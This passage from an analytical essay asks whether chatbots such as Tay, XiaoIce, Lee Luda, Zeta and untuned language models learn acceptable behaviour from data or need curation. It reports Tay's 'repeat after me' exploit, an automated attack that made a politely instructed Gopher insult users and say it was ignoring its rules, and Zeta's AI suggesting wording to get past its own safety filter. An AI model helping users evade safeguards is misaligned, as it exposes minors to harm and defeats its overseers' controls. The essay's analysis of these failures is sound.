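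He didn't name the vulnerability, and his wording fits two different ones. He may have meant the "repeat after me" function, which would be an ordinary software fault of the kind a tester should find before release. Or he may have meant that hostile messages could enter a store that Tay used to answer everybody, which would be a failure of learning.

Lee also explained that the idea for Tay came from XiaoIce, whose success in China made the company wonder whether a similar chatbot would appeal to people in a radically different culture. This suggests that the two systems had something in common, but it doesn't show how much.

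Microsoft has never published which techniques Tay used, what public data went into it, how the team cleaned that data, or whether one user's words could reach another user. It also hasn't released a full log of the tweets. With that log and a copy of Tay's data from the morning of the launch, a researcher could probably settle the question in a few days.

### How XiaoIce chose its replies

XiaoIce is much better documented than Tay. Zhou, Li and colleagues, who built it, describe it in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) as an artificial companion with which people are meant to form long-term emotional bonds. They report 660 million "active" users by July 2018, by which they mean subscribers. Chen (2021) reported the same figure. When Tay appeared, XiaoIce had between 20 million and 150 million users, the figures Zhou and colleagues list for August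 2015 and August 2016.

For most of its early life, XiaoIce worked by retrieval, choosing its replies from a store of paired messages and replies. These pairs came first from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch, the team added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By then, 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. XiaoIce was therefore learning from its users while its output fed its own future data, an arrangement that sceptics worry about.

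But people intervened at almost every step. To choose a persona, the designers collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users turned out to be young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic and funny. They then filtered the store, keeping only pairs with empathetic replies that fitted this persona, and removing inappropriate content and personal information.

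When a user writes something, XiaoIce retrieves up to 400 candidate replies from the store. From August 2017 a neural network added up to 20 more, and the system also searches a separate collection of sentences from lectures and news articles. A ranking model scores all the candidates, and XiaoIce picks at random among those above a threshold. The team trained this model on 50,000 dialogues in which people had rated each reply 0, 1 or 2. In one example, similar to the failed driving test, a user writes "I did not pass the exam." The reply "It depends on whom you compare against" gets 0, "Don't worry, try it next time" gets 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" gets 2.

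If no candidate is good enough, or if the user's message contains improper content, XiaoIce uses a reply staff wrote in advance, such as a suggestion to talk about something else. A user who tries to bait it may therefore get a change of subject instead of a reply from the store.

Zhou and colleagues compared different sources of candidate replies, using the same ranking model each time. Human judges gave the lowest mark to 35% of replies when the candidates came only from the store, 67% when they came only from the neural network, and 23% when they came from both. These marks measure whether a reply is relevant and warm enough to keep someone talking, which is only loosely related to whether it is acceptable. The network was also primitive by present standards. Still, imitation alone gave poor results in 2018, even with filtered data and a trained ranker.

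This paper is of limited use in explaining 2016, because the filtering it describes relies on a module for detecting emotion and personality that Microsoft released only in July 2018. XiaoIce must have used some simpler method when Microsoft launched Tay, and it is unclear how well that worked.

### XiaoIce's own trouble

XiaoIce got into trouble in China, mostly over politics and sex. In November 2016, Lui (2016) reported in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* that Microsoft had admitted the chatbot filtered some subjects but wouldn't make clear whether these included politically sensitive ones. The next year, the internet company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging app QQ. The journalist Coco Liu took the title *My China Dream is moving to the United States* from XiaoIce's reply to a question about the "China Dream", a Chinese government slogan.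 Tencent also withdrew another chatbot, BabyQ, which had told users that it didn't love the Communist Party. According to InsideHook, XiaoIce's adult and political conversations led to its removal from both QQ and WeChat.

A joke about emigrating is hardly abusive or hateful, so the political incidents mainly show that a government's standard can differ from that of the people in the conversation. They also show that XiaoIce's filters let some unwanted replies through, even after years of work. The company later added a stronger filter that went beyond keywords, and Input's *Her is unfolding in China but the AI has even more beaus* reports that users complained it had made the chatbot stupider.

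A more serious worry is that the designers were selecting for long conversations. Their main measure of success was the average number of turns in a conversation, which rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth, compared with 9 between people. They judged comments on users' photographs by how often users carried on talking afterwards, rather than by human labels. Implicit feedback of this kind made the chatbot in Pang and colleagues' experiment more controversial when it was the only criterion.

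In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, a user says he has never had such a feeling before, and XiaoIce replies that such a feeling starts now. Sixth Tone reports that a 22-year-old man wrote to XiaoIce from a rooftop that he was about to kill himself. It answered, "No matter what happens, I'll always be there," and he stepped back from the ledge. Two years later he was calling it his girlfriend. The reply may have saved his life, and it is hard to call it unacceptable. But a system that selects replies because they keep lonely people talking could easily become manipulative, and a filter against swearing wouldn't catch that. Li Di, who ran the XiaoIce company, told Sixth Tone that it had no comprehensive ethical guidelines except on crimes.

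### Why the outcomes differed

The simplest explanation is that Tay had worse users. Users on 4chan treated it as a target and shared a working exploit within minutes, whereas many of XiaoIce's users were looking for company. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a newspaper report that people often turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or the loss of a job. The hostility towards Tay was unusual because it was organised. With tens of millions of users, XiaoIce must have had plenty of hostile ones too, and one of the long conversations that Zhou and colleagues print opens with the user calling it stupid.

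Twitter made it easy and rewarding to organise like this, since everyone could see the results and share them. People mostly talked to XiaoIce in messaging apps, where an appalling reply might never reach a journalist, so it may have seemed better behaved partly because the public saw fewer of its replies. But other people could see some of its replies too, because it also ran on Weibo, a public network similar to Twitter, and users had added it to 1.5 million group chats within three days of its launch.

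Censorship is another possible explanation. Chinese platforms delete much political speech, so XiaoIce may have drawn on tamer text, and its users had reasons to be careful. This would explain a lack of political extremism better than a lack of ordinary cruelty, which censors care less about. XiaoIce's designers also released versions in Japan in 2015 and the United States in 2016, and neither state censors conversation in this way.

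In the United States, Tay's successor was Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019. According to the AI Incident Database, Zo shut down any talk of politics or religion and left the conversation if the user persisted. Blocking whole subjects means that someone who mentions going to a mosque gets the same treatment as someone trying to provoke abuse of Muslims. Even with these blocks, a reporter got Zo to call the Quran violent.

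Curation is the remaining possible explanation. Both chatbots had filtered data and lines written by staff, so the difference can't be that Microsoft supervised only one of them. It may be that XiaoIce's team had more practice. By March 2016 they had run it in public for 22 months, and could have found and closed many gaps like those that ruined Tay in an afternoon. The selection that Zhou and colleagues describe is also the best available explanation for why XiaoIce could reuse billions of its own conversations without getting steadily nastier.

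Tay and XiaoIce differed in their users, platform, country and age, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered most. For Tay's worst tweets alone, I would guess the main cause was the echo function combined with an organised group of users, since those two are enough to explain the tweets without the other factors.

 The echo function would have let that group produce such tweets even if Tay had learned nothing and its data had been spotless.

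XiaoIce is stronger evidence than Tay on whether chatbots can learn acceptable behaviour from unsupervised interaction, because its designers documented that it learned from its users. But they filtered, labelled and ranked what it learned from, so it doesn't show that unsupervised learning works. It doesn't show that the filtering was necessary either, because nobody has published how XiaoIce behaved without it. Tay is harder to use as evidence for either side because it may not have changed through interaction at all, though Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky treat it as a warning about software that does.

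If Smerity is right, Tay still supports the sceptics' premise about imitation, because a program that reuses what people have said online will reuse some of the worst of it. The problem would then be the data Microsoft chose before the launch, and keeping Tay from learning afterwards would not have helped. A chatbot can also sound like hostile users without learning permanently from them, as Grok did in July 2025 when it took on the tone of the threads it was answering.

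## Lee Luda: a chatbot built from private conversations

Lee Luda (also written Iruda) was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020 and suspended it on 11 January 2021, after it had insulted minorities and given out other people's personal details. Luda took its replies from messages that people had sent one another. Unlike the hostile users who attacked Tay from its first day, these people weren't trying to corrupt a chatbot, and many of them later complained that they hadn't known their messages would be used for one.

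### Where the messages came from

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed people's relationships. According to Kim (2021), users of the company's dating-advice app submitted excerpts from their conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service, to get advice. The app had 2.3 million downloads, and Scatter Lab advertised that it had collected 10 billion conversations.

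Other sources give different figures. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reports that the developers put the total at about 100 billion messages between couples. The most reliable count probably comes from the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national data protection regulator, which investigated the company. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a summary of the regulator's decision, Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, an average of nearly 16,000 each.

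Scatter Lab put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database, and Luda answered each user by selecting one of them instead of generating new text. The early XiaoIce also used this method, called retrieval. Users may have found Luda so natural to talk to because a young woman had originally typed each reply to somebody she knew.

XiaoIce's team selected messages for sympathy and good manners, whereas the criteria the regulator describes for Luda's database are age and sex. These criteria gave Luda the voice of a young woman but did not exclude messages unsuitable for a stranger to hear. Scatter Lab may also have filtered out some offensive language, so Luda isn't a pure example of imitating raw conversation, though it is much closer to one than XiaoIce.

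The messages were also not a representative sample of how South Koreans talk. People who ask an app for dating advice may be going through a difficult time, and couples say things to each other that they would never say at work. The other person in each conversation may not have agreed to share it. One commentary in the AI Incident Database argues that Scatter Lab needed consent from everyone in a conversation before collecting it.

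### Hateful answers

Luda was an immediate success. By 13 January, two days after the suspension, Yonhap's *(News Focus) Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reported more than 750,000 users. Screenshots of its conversations were also circulating by then. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scatter Lab* entry, they showed the chatbot using derogatory language when asked about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities.

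Users chose the questions, and some were no doubt hoping for a scandal. But the wording of the answers came from the database, and a chatbot should be able to respond to the word "lesbian" without insulting anyone.

A retrieval system could produce such an answer in two ways. In the simpler case, a woman had expressed a prejudice in private, and the program retrieved her message when somebody asked Luda a similar question. In the other, the original message was harmless but became hateful when used to answer a different question. For example, a woman whose boyfriend asked what she thought of the neighbours' dogs might have replied "ugh, I can't stand them", and the program might later send that sentence to a user who had asked about lesbians.

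More data and a better model should help with bad matches like the one about dogs, because the program would follow the subject of a conversation more closely. They wouldn't help with answers that expressed real prejudice, because those were already accurate matches. Without the original messages, nobody can tell how many of Luda's offensive answers were of each kind, so the case doesn't show how much a more capable system would have helped.

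It also doesn't show how often Luda was offensive. Suppose, to invent some figures, that each of the 750,000 users had received 50 replies and one reply in 100,000 had been hateful. Users could still have photographed 375 hateful replies.

### Sexual harassment by users

Some users sexually harassed Luda. *AI 챗봇 이루다의 문제점 파헤치기*, an article in the Korean technology magazine 요즘IT, lists this separately from the hate speech. That is sensible because the two problems had different causes. The harassment came from users, and no choice of training data would have prevented it.

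Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the regulator found violations at Text At and Science of Love, including the handling of information about people's sex lives without separate consent. The apps' data therefore included intimate material. Luda searched lovers' messages for a fitting reply, so it could easily find a willing answer to a sexual advance. This is an inference from how the system worked, but it would explain why such a chatbot was easy to misuse.

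If so, the reply was acceptable in the original conversation, between two adults in a relationship who both welcomed it, but not when a chatbot sent it to anyone who asked, on a service that did not check users' ages.

There is no sign that harassing Luda changed what it said to other people. The regulator traced its replies to KakaoTalk messages and did not suggest that users had taught it anything in its three weeks of operation.

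### Other people's addresses

Luda's answers also included real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers, according to Kim, and this was how many people learned where its data had come from. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that by 10 January, users of Science of Love were protesting that their conversations seemed to have leaked.

This failure came entirely from the data and from how Scatter Lab handled it. The regulator found that the company had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training on the messages. The response database was so large that if even one message in 100,000 contained a bank account number, the database would contain 1,000 of them.

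Of Luda's failures, its disclosure of addresses is the strongest evidence that good conversations are not enough to produce a good chatbot. A woman who texts her address to her boyfriend has done nothing wrong. No toxicity classifier would flag the message, no moderator would delete it, and no bystander would object to it. Even if everyone in the data had behaved impeccably, a program that copied them faithfully would still have given a woman's address to a stranger.

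The same is true of the lovers' messages. Luda shows that imitation can fail even when people behave well, and not only because they sometimes behave badly, which is the reason sceptics usually give. Whether a remark is acceptable depends on who is speaking to whom, and a chatbot isn't in the position of the person it copies.

As people who trust in scale can argue, Luda seems to have been too crude to distinguish friends from strangers. A large model that reads context might learn that people give their addresses to friends and couriers but not to strangers who have just said hello, and a model that writes its own sentences has less need to repeat real addresses. But the data showed how women talk to people they know. Even a large model would have to treat the user as a stranger to apply what it had learned about strangers, which would conflict with Scatter Lab's aim of selling Luda as a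 friend.

### The regulator's decision

Scatter Lab apologised for the offensive remarks. It promised to improve the service so that Luda "won't make those comments in the future" (채, 2021). The title of 채's article, *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, indicates that the official investigation was about something else.

On 28 April 2021 the regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. Jo divides this into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. It was the first time the regulator had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The main issue was consent. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that people logging in for dating advice could not have foreseen Luda from those words. It also found that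 the company had posted AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. The regulator's chairman said even the experts it consulted had disagreed.

The decision bears only indirectly on whether Luda could have learned acceptable behaviour from its data. Scatter Lab would have avoided the fine if it had obtained proper consent and removed every name, but Luda could still have given the same answers about lesbians. Civic groups petitioned a different body, the National Human Rights Commission, about the discriminatory remarks, according to The Korea Herald's *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda* (2021).

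Users of the apps also sued Scatter Lab. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025, and Scatter Lab appears to have lost, based on a headline in ZDNet Korea's *스캐터랩, 日서 '제타' 월 매출 11억 돌파…수익화 '기대'* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

### The second Luda

Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reports that four days after suspending Luda, Scatter Lab announced it would discard the database and conversation model used to build the chatbot once the official investigations were over. By August the company was working on a comeback. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told 채 (2021), in *[INTERVIEW] Lee Lu-da 2.0* that for some users Luda had been the only friend who loved and encouraged them.

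Luda later returned as Luda 2.0. Seminar slides from Hanyang University (2023), dated January 2023, listed it alongside ChatGPT and Meta's BlenderBot 3 and classed it as a chatbot for small talk and relationships. In *Nutty*, Liu and Zheng (2023) reviewed the messaging app that carried it, where users could talk to Luda and a second AI friend called Daon. They assessed the app as a way to practise Korean, which suggests how far Luda's reputation had recovered.

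Scatter Lab is usually said to have made four changes: the new Luda generated its replies instead of retrieving them, people labelled examples of abuse, classifiers trained on those labels screened conversations, and the company published principles for its chatbots. The principles are the best documented. Asia Economy's *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'* mentions the company's claim that it drew up ethical guidelines as a lesson from the first Luda. The other three changes are safest to treat as the company's own description. So are any claims about how well the changes worked, because a developer that tests its own chatbot also chooses the test conversations and decides what counts as a safe reply.

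If the description is accurate, the changes match the failures fairly well. Generating replies would stop the program from sending a stored message word for word, which should prevent most of the leaks, although a model can still reproduce pieces of its training data. This change wouldn't do much about prejudice, since a model that imitates the same people will tend to repeat their opinions. The labels and classifiers would be needed for that, and they could also catch a user's harassment before the chatbot answered it, which changing the reply model alone can't reliably do.

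Generation changes the method, while the labels, classifiers and principles all add curation. Scatter Lab had one of the largest collections of private conversation any chatbot developer has described, and evidently didn't think more conversations alone would make Luda fit to return.

That is good evidence of what the company believed, but weaker evidence of what was necessary. After a national scandal and a fine, any company would have added safeguards, whether or not the new model needed them. The data, the method and the filtering also seem to have changed together, so even if the second Luda had a spotless record, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. A fairer test would be to ask the new model the same questions about minorities with its classifiers switched off. If it still answered decently, the model or its data would be responsible.

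### From Luda to Zeta

It is unclear whether Luda is still available. Scatter Lab's main product is now Zeta, an app released in April 2024 in which users make up stories with AI characters. According to The Korea Herald's *Zeta gains traction in Japan, eyes US expansion*, it runs on the company's own language model and had about 1.5 million monthly users at the start of 2026, over 90% of them in their teens and twenties. Advertising partly funds Zeta. Kim Jong-youn told the newspaper that this works only if users stay highly engaged, which is "why we focus so heavily on fun".

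A fiction app has different standards from an artificial friend, since a villain in a story may reasonably say villainous things. But Zeta's safeguards have had serious problems. Segye Ilbo's *청소년 유해 대화 우려에…제타, 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한* reports that in 2026 the office of Hwang Jung-a, a member of the National Assembly, tested the app's "safe mode" for young users. A detection model blocked more than 200 harmful messages, but some of the safeguards failed after repeated attempts, and the app produced scenes of sexual violence and exploitation involving characters who were minors. In some cases the AI itself suggested wording that would get past the filter.

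A model that can suggest wording to get past the filter has learned something about what the filter blocks, and here that made its behaviour worse. The classifier could block particular sentences without training the model to avoid the subject. Scatter Lab seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It promised better detection and escalating penalties for persistent misuse, and said it would make the model produce less unsuitable content and stop it from helping people evade the safeguards. It also planned monthly tests by people trying to break the system, and a default limit of three hours a day for young users.

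In November 2026 Zeta disappeared from Apple's App Store. 이 (2026), in *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?*, wrote that Apple's stricter review of AI content might be responsible, and Scatter Lab said it was in talks with Apple. Six days later the company announced a new safety team reporting directly to Kim, according to Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026).

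## Language models without behavioural tuning: what scale alone gives

The second Luda changed in too many ways at once to show what a better model achieves alone. Researchers can test this more directly by measuring what language models write when they have had no training in how to behave. Some experiments keep the training text fixed and vary only the size of the model, which comes close to testing the claim that scale is enough to produce acceptable behaviour.

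### Two chatbots trained on online conversation

Microsoft's DialoGPT was an attempt to turn GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into a chatbot. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained models of three sizes, the largest with 762 million weights, on 147 million exchanges posted on Reddit between 2005 and 2017. The models learned to predict each reply from the messages before it. Judges who compared the middle-sized model's replies with replies written by people found the model's more relevant 45% of the time and the people's 47%.

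The team filtered the exchanges used to train DialoGPT, removing replies that contained phrases from a large blocklist and leaving out many Reddit communities that were likely to contain offensive content. The model still produced occasional toxic replies, so the team withheld the code for generating replies. They also warned that it might agree with unethical or biased statements. Their judges rated relevance, informativeness and resemblance to a human, so the paper doesn't show how often the model was offensive or whether the larger versions were less so.

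Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a score that needed no human labels. A second model predicted the user's message from the chatbot's reply, and replies that made the message easier to predict scored higher. This should have discouraged bland answers, but the chatbot ended up repeating the user's message.

Google's Meena was a more ambitious test of scale. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a single bigger model with more data could hold a good conversation without hand-built components like XiaoIce's. Meena had 2.6 billion weights and learned from 40 billion words of social media conversation. The team measured its predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average error per token. Its best perplexity was 10.2, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between ten equally likely options for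 each token.

Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two pass rates rose almost exactly in step with better prediction, reaching 72% for the best version, compared with 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that training on more social media conversation could make a chatbot as sensible as a human.

That is good evidence that scale improves coherence, but a coherent reply can still be rude. When one test conversation opened with "You must have read a lot of books", Meena answered "Reading's for nerds", and the judges marked the reply as both sensible and specific.

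The team also filtered Meena's data, deleting messages that a commercial classifier flagged as potentially offensive, along with every reply beneath them. This must have removed many objections to offensive remarks, and those objections could have taught a model that people disliked such remarks. Another classifier screened Meena's replies when the full version talked to people.

Google didn't let the public talk to Meena. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*, the company would not release a demo until it had vetted the model for safety and bias. Business Insider, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that executives later blocked attempts to send the chatbot to outside researchers, add it to Google Assistant or launch a public demo, saying it fell short of Google's safety and fairness standards. In Fox Business' *How Google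 became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Google spokesman pointed to the gap between a research prototype and a product people can safely use every day. None of these accounts gives a failure rate, and Google had a reputation to protect, so its caution is only weak evidence of how Meena behaved.

### How often an untuned model turns abusive

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text when they haven't been trained to avoid it. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter from each of four toxicity bands, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Five models each generated 25 short continuations of every prompt. Perspective API scored the continuations, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

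When the prompt was harmless, the smallest version of GPT-2 had a 48% chance of writing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, the chance was 50%. Toxic prompts raised these figures to 88% and 87%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but OpenAI designed GPT-3's data to resemble GPT-2's.

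Each of these percentages is the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 tries, so the rate per try is much lower. If every harmless prompt were equally risky, a 48% chance over 25 tries would mean a rate of 2.6% per try. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average is somewhat higher. A replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), found that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs exceeded the same toxicity threshold. Most of what an untuned model writes is therefore inoffensive, as people who trust in scale would expect, but it is still not good enough for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, notes that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be very problematic.

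Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic. At least 40,000 of the documents had been shared in a pro-Trump Reddit community that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 in a white nationalist one that it banned. OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive communities when collecting the text. An open-source imitation of the collection had only half the proportion of toxic documents, so a filter doesn't guarantee cleaner data.

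### Why a larger model can be both better and worse

DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of size. It compares Gopher models with 44 million to 280 billion weights, all trained on the same text for the same number of tokens.

Without a prompt, these models wrote little toxic text, slightly less than their training data contained, and the larger ones wrote no more of it than the smaller ones. With the prompts from Gehman and colleagues, more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and this tendency grew stronger with model size until it levelled off at about 7 billion weights. Larger models were also better at recognising toxicity. After seeing 20 labelled examples, the largest model rated a toxic comment as more toxic than a harmless one about 76% of the time, while the smallest did no better than guessing.

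Both results make sense if larger models use context better. A model too small to tell hostile messages from friendly ones would be equally offensive to everyone. If people mostly answer abuse with abuse, a larger model that imitated them accurately would be more polite to friendly users and ruder to hostile ones, even if its overall rate of offence stayed the same.

It is unclear whether larger models respond to abuse with abuse because people do. Among the sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, those with a toxic first half were slightly less likely to have a toxic second half, though the researchers' selection of sentences may explain much of this. *GLaM* found that another large model closely matched the toxicity of its prompts, and mentions a frequent observation that prompts sometimes influence such models too strongly. If that is the reason for the abuse, the models are partly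 failing to imitate people, and better models might be less abusive.

A few lines of instruction mostly stopped toxicity from rising with model size. DeepMind's researchers began each conversation by describing Gopher as a polite, respectful assistant that avoided offensive language. With this description, toxicity tended to fall slightly as the models grew, except in answers to the most toxic questions. Another team found that a prompt also stopped the rise in its own models, using a different toxicity classifier.

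This gives some support to the scale side, since the larger models seem to have followed the instruction better. But somebody had to write the instruction, and it was easy to get around. An automated attack led the instructed model to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes from its training data. Sometimes it began a reply by saying that it was ignoring the request not to discuss politics or religion, which shows that a model can state a norm without following it.

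All the models predicted tweets in African American English less accurately than tweets by white Americans, and the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. A system that predicts one group's speech less accurately will probably also be worse at telling that group's jokes from its insults.

### GPT-4chan and the choice of community

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, a publicly available language model, on posts from 4chan's politics board, where users had organised against Tay six years earlier. AI Incident Database's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that the data contained 3.3 million threads, and *Automated Trolling* reports more than 134 million posts.

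The result, GPT-4chan, wrote like the board's users. According to The Gradient (2022), Kilcher's bots posted more than 30,000 messages there in a few days, and the frequency of their posts across the board gave them away. Kilcher said that the model perfectly captured the board's mix of "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust". Further training on the board's posts had changed how GPT-J wrote without changing its size.

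Gehman and colleagues had already run an experiment similar to Kilcher's, but with the controlled comparison his lacked. They trained GPT-2 further on web documents, using toxic documents in one case and non-toxic ones in the other. Before this training, the model had a 48% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation of a harmless prompt. The toxic documents raised that to 77% and the non-toxic ones lowered it to 23%. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs, without further training, lowered it only to 43%. The choice of text made far more difference here than the thousandfold difference in size between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

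Kilcher defended the experiment as a prank on a board where people expect bots and bad language. GPT-4chan may have behaved acceptably by the board's standards, but a standard that counts everyone affected must include the groups its posts abused. Many AI researchers condemned the release. In a comment on *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would keep the model online with clear warnings because it was useful to the field. Hugging Face later blocked access, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times.

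Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, because it scored slightly better on a test about common misconceptions. The Gradient considered this weak evidence, since all the models scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test. Further training could therefore have improved GPT-4chan's score simply by making it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly.

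### A thousand examples, or three

People who trust in scale can reply that a base model has also been trained on a lot of considerate conversation, and may need very little help to behave like the people in it. Two experiments from 2023 support this view.

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou, Pengfei Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, about a thirteenth of the number of demonstrations used for InstructGPT. They used no ratings or reinforcement learning. Judges thought the resulting model, also called LIMA, gave answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of comparisons. It also responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive or harmful requests. The team proposed that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with users.

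The 1,000 examples were unusually well chosen. The researchers wrote some themselves, including 13 that showed how to refuse all or part of a harmful request, and took most of the others from popular answers on websites such as Stack Exchange. In a further experiment with a smaller model, training on filtered rather than unfiltered Stack Exchange answers raised the model's score by about half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples made almost no difference. These results may not hold for other stages of training.

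In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used no fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, places a short description of a helpful and harmless assistant and as few as three sample exchanges before the user's question. In the team's own tests, base models prompted this way did about as well as post-trained models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later found that URIAL fell short of fine-tuning on established benchmarks, so the original tests may have slightly overstated its performance.

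Lin and colleagues also compared a base model with its tuned version one token at a time. Given the same preceding text, the token the tuned model chose was the base model's top-ranked token 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. Many of the differences were in safety warnings and in matters of style, such as phrases that open or link sentences. Tuning therefore changes little, but a small change can matter a lot. If somebody has failed a driving test, a reply that begins with "sorry" will probably continue quite differently from one that begins with "lol", even if the two models would choose nearly all the same later words when given the same preceding text.

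These results are strong evidence against the idea that good behaviour requires a large amount of labelled data. The behaviour was plausibly there all along, but it still needed curation, because the base model could evidently produce cruel replies as well as considerate ones and somebody had to choose between them. Three rude examples would probably have steered the model just as well as three polite ones. In both experiments the researchers made the choice, in one case with an introduction short enough to fit at the top of a conversation.

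### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to remove the human examples as well. Suppose that a developer has thousands of pairs of chatbot replies and wants to know which reply in each pair is more helpful and harmless. The method begins with random labels for a few pairs, then searches for a set of labels that fit together well. It scores each set D with

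U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

Here P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. α sets the balance between the two. The search adds and changes labels to raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The method used no human labels and was tested on checking mathematical answers, spotting common misconceptions and comparing chatbot replies. It worked about as well as training on the correct labels, and better than training on labels from paid crowdworkers. This is probably the best evidence so far that a language model already contains a usable standard for judging replies.

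People still chose which of the model's many concepts to apply by putting the words "helpful and harmless" in the question. The same search could presumably have sorted the replies by rudeness if they had asked about that instead. The method also depends on the model already having the concept. It failed when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, because nothing in the model's training made that a natural way to judge poems. So a developer can reduce the curated signal to a phrase, provided the phrase refers to a concept the model already has.

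A model's ability to label replies well also doesn't determine how it will talk. The labels affect its behaviour only if a developer trains it further on them, and by choosing to do so, the developer is again specifying what behaviour they want.

### Choosing the pretraining text

Developers can also influence behaviour much earlier, by changing the pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) confirms that filtering out toxic text makes models less toxic but worse at detecting toxicity. Surprisingly, filtering for quality instead made the model generate more toxic text.

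Removing all offensive text from the training data may not be the best policy either. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added 4chan posts to the pretraining data of small language models. The models became more toxic at first, but they also formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to steer them away from it. After steering, they could be less toxic than models trained without the posts. A base model trained on some abusive text may therefore be a better starting point for an assistant, as long as it is then steered away from toxicity.

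Other researchers have rewritten or added text instead of only removing it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages to put them in a safer context, added examples of refusals, and marked harmful passages so that the model could learn to avoid them. On standard safety tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly to some models' training data. Extra text about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra text about well-behaved AI reduced their score on a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

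In these experiments, base models of the same size behaved very differently. This is some evidence against the view that any kind of raw text is good enough if there is a lot of it. However, the models were small by current standards. A much larger one might be less sensitive to the proportions in its data, or might need only a little good text to learn from.

### Why recent base models are no clean test

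Testing how a base model behaves can mislead, because a model can appear well behaved when it is only incompetent. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a test of 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a major West African language. Before the researchers tuned it, the model refused every request. But a second model, used as a judge, rated 96% of the refusals as poor quality, and the first model also gave unhelpful answers to 74% of harmless requests. It couldn't write Hausa well enough to say anything harmful. A larger model with better Hausa would lose this protection, so in this case scale could easily make the behaviour worse.

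A competent base model raises a different problem, because pretraining data drawn from recent web pages contains a large amount of text by tuned assistants, including their apologies, warnings and refusals. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since OpenAI released it in November 2022. Some developers also add such text deliberately. Alibaba, for example, has reported using tuned versions of its earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data for Qwen2.5.

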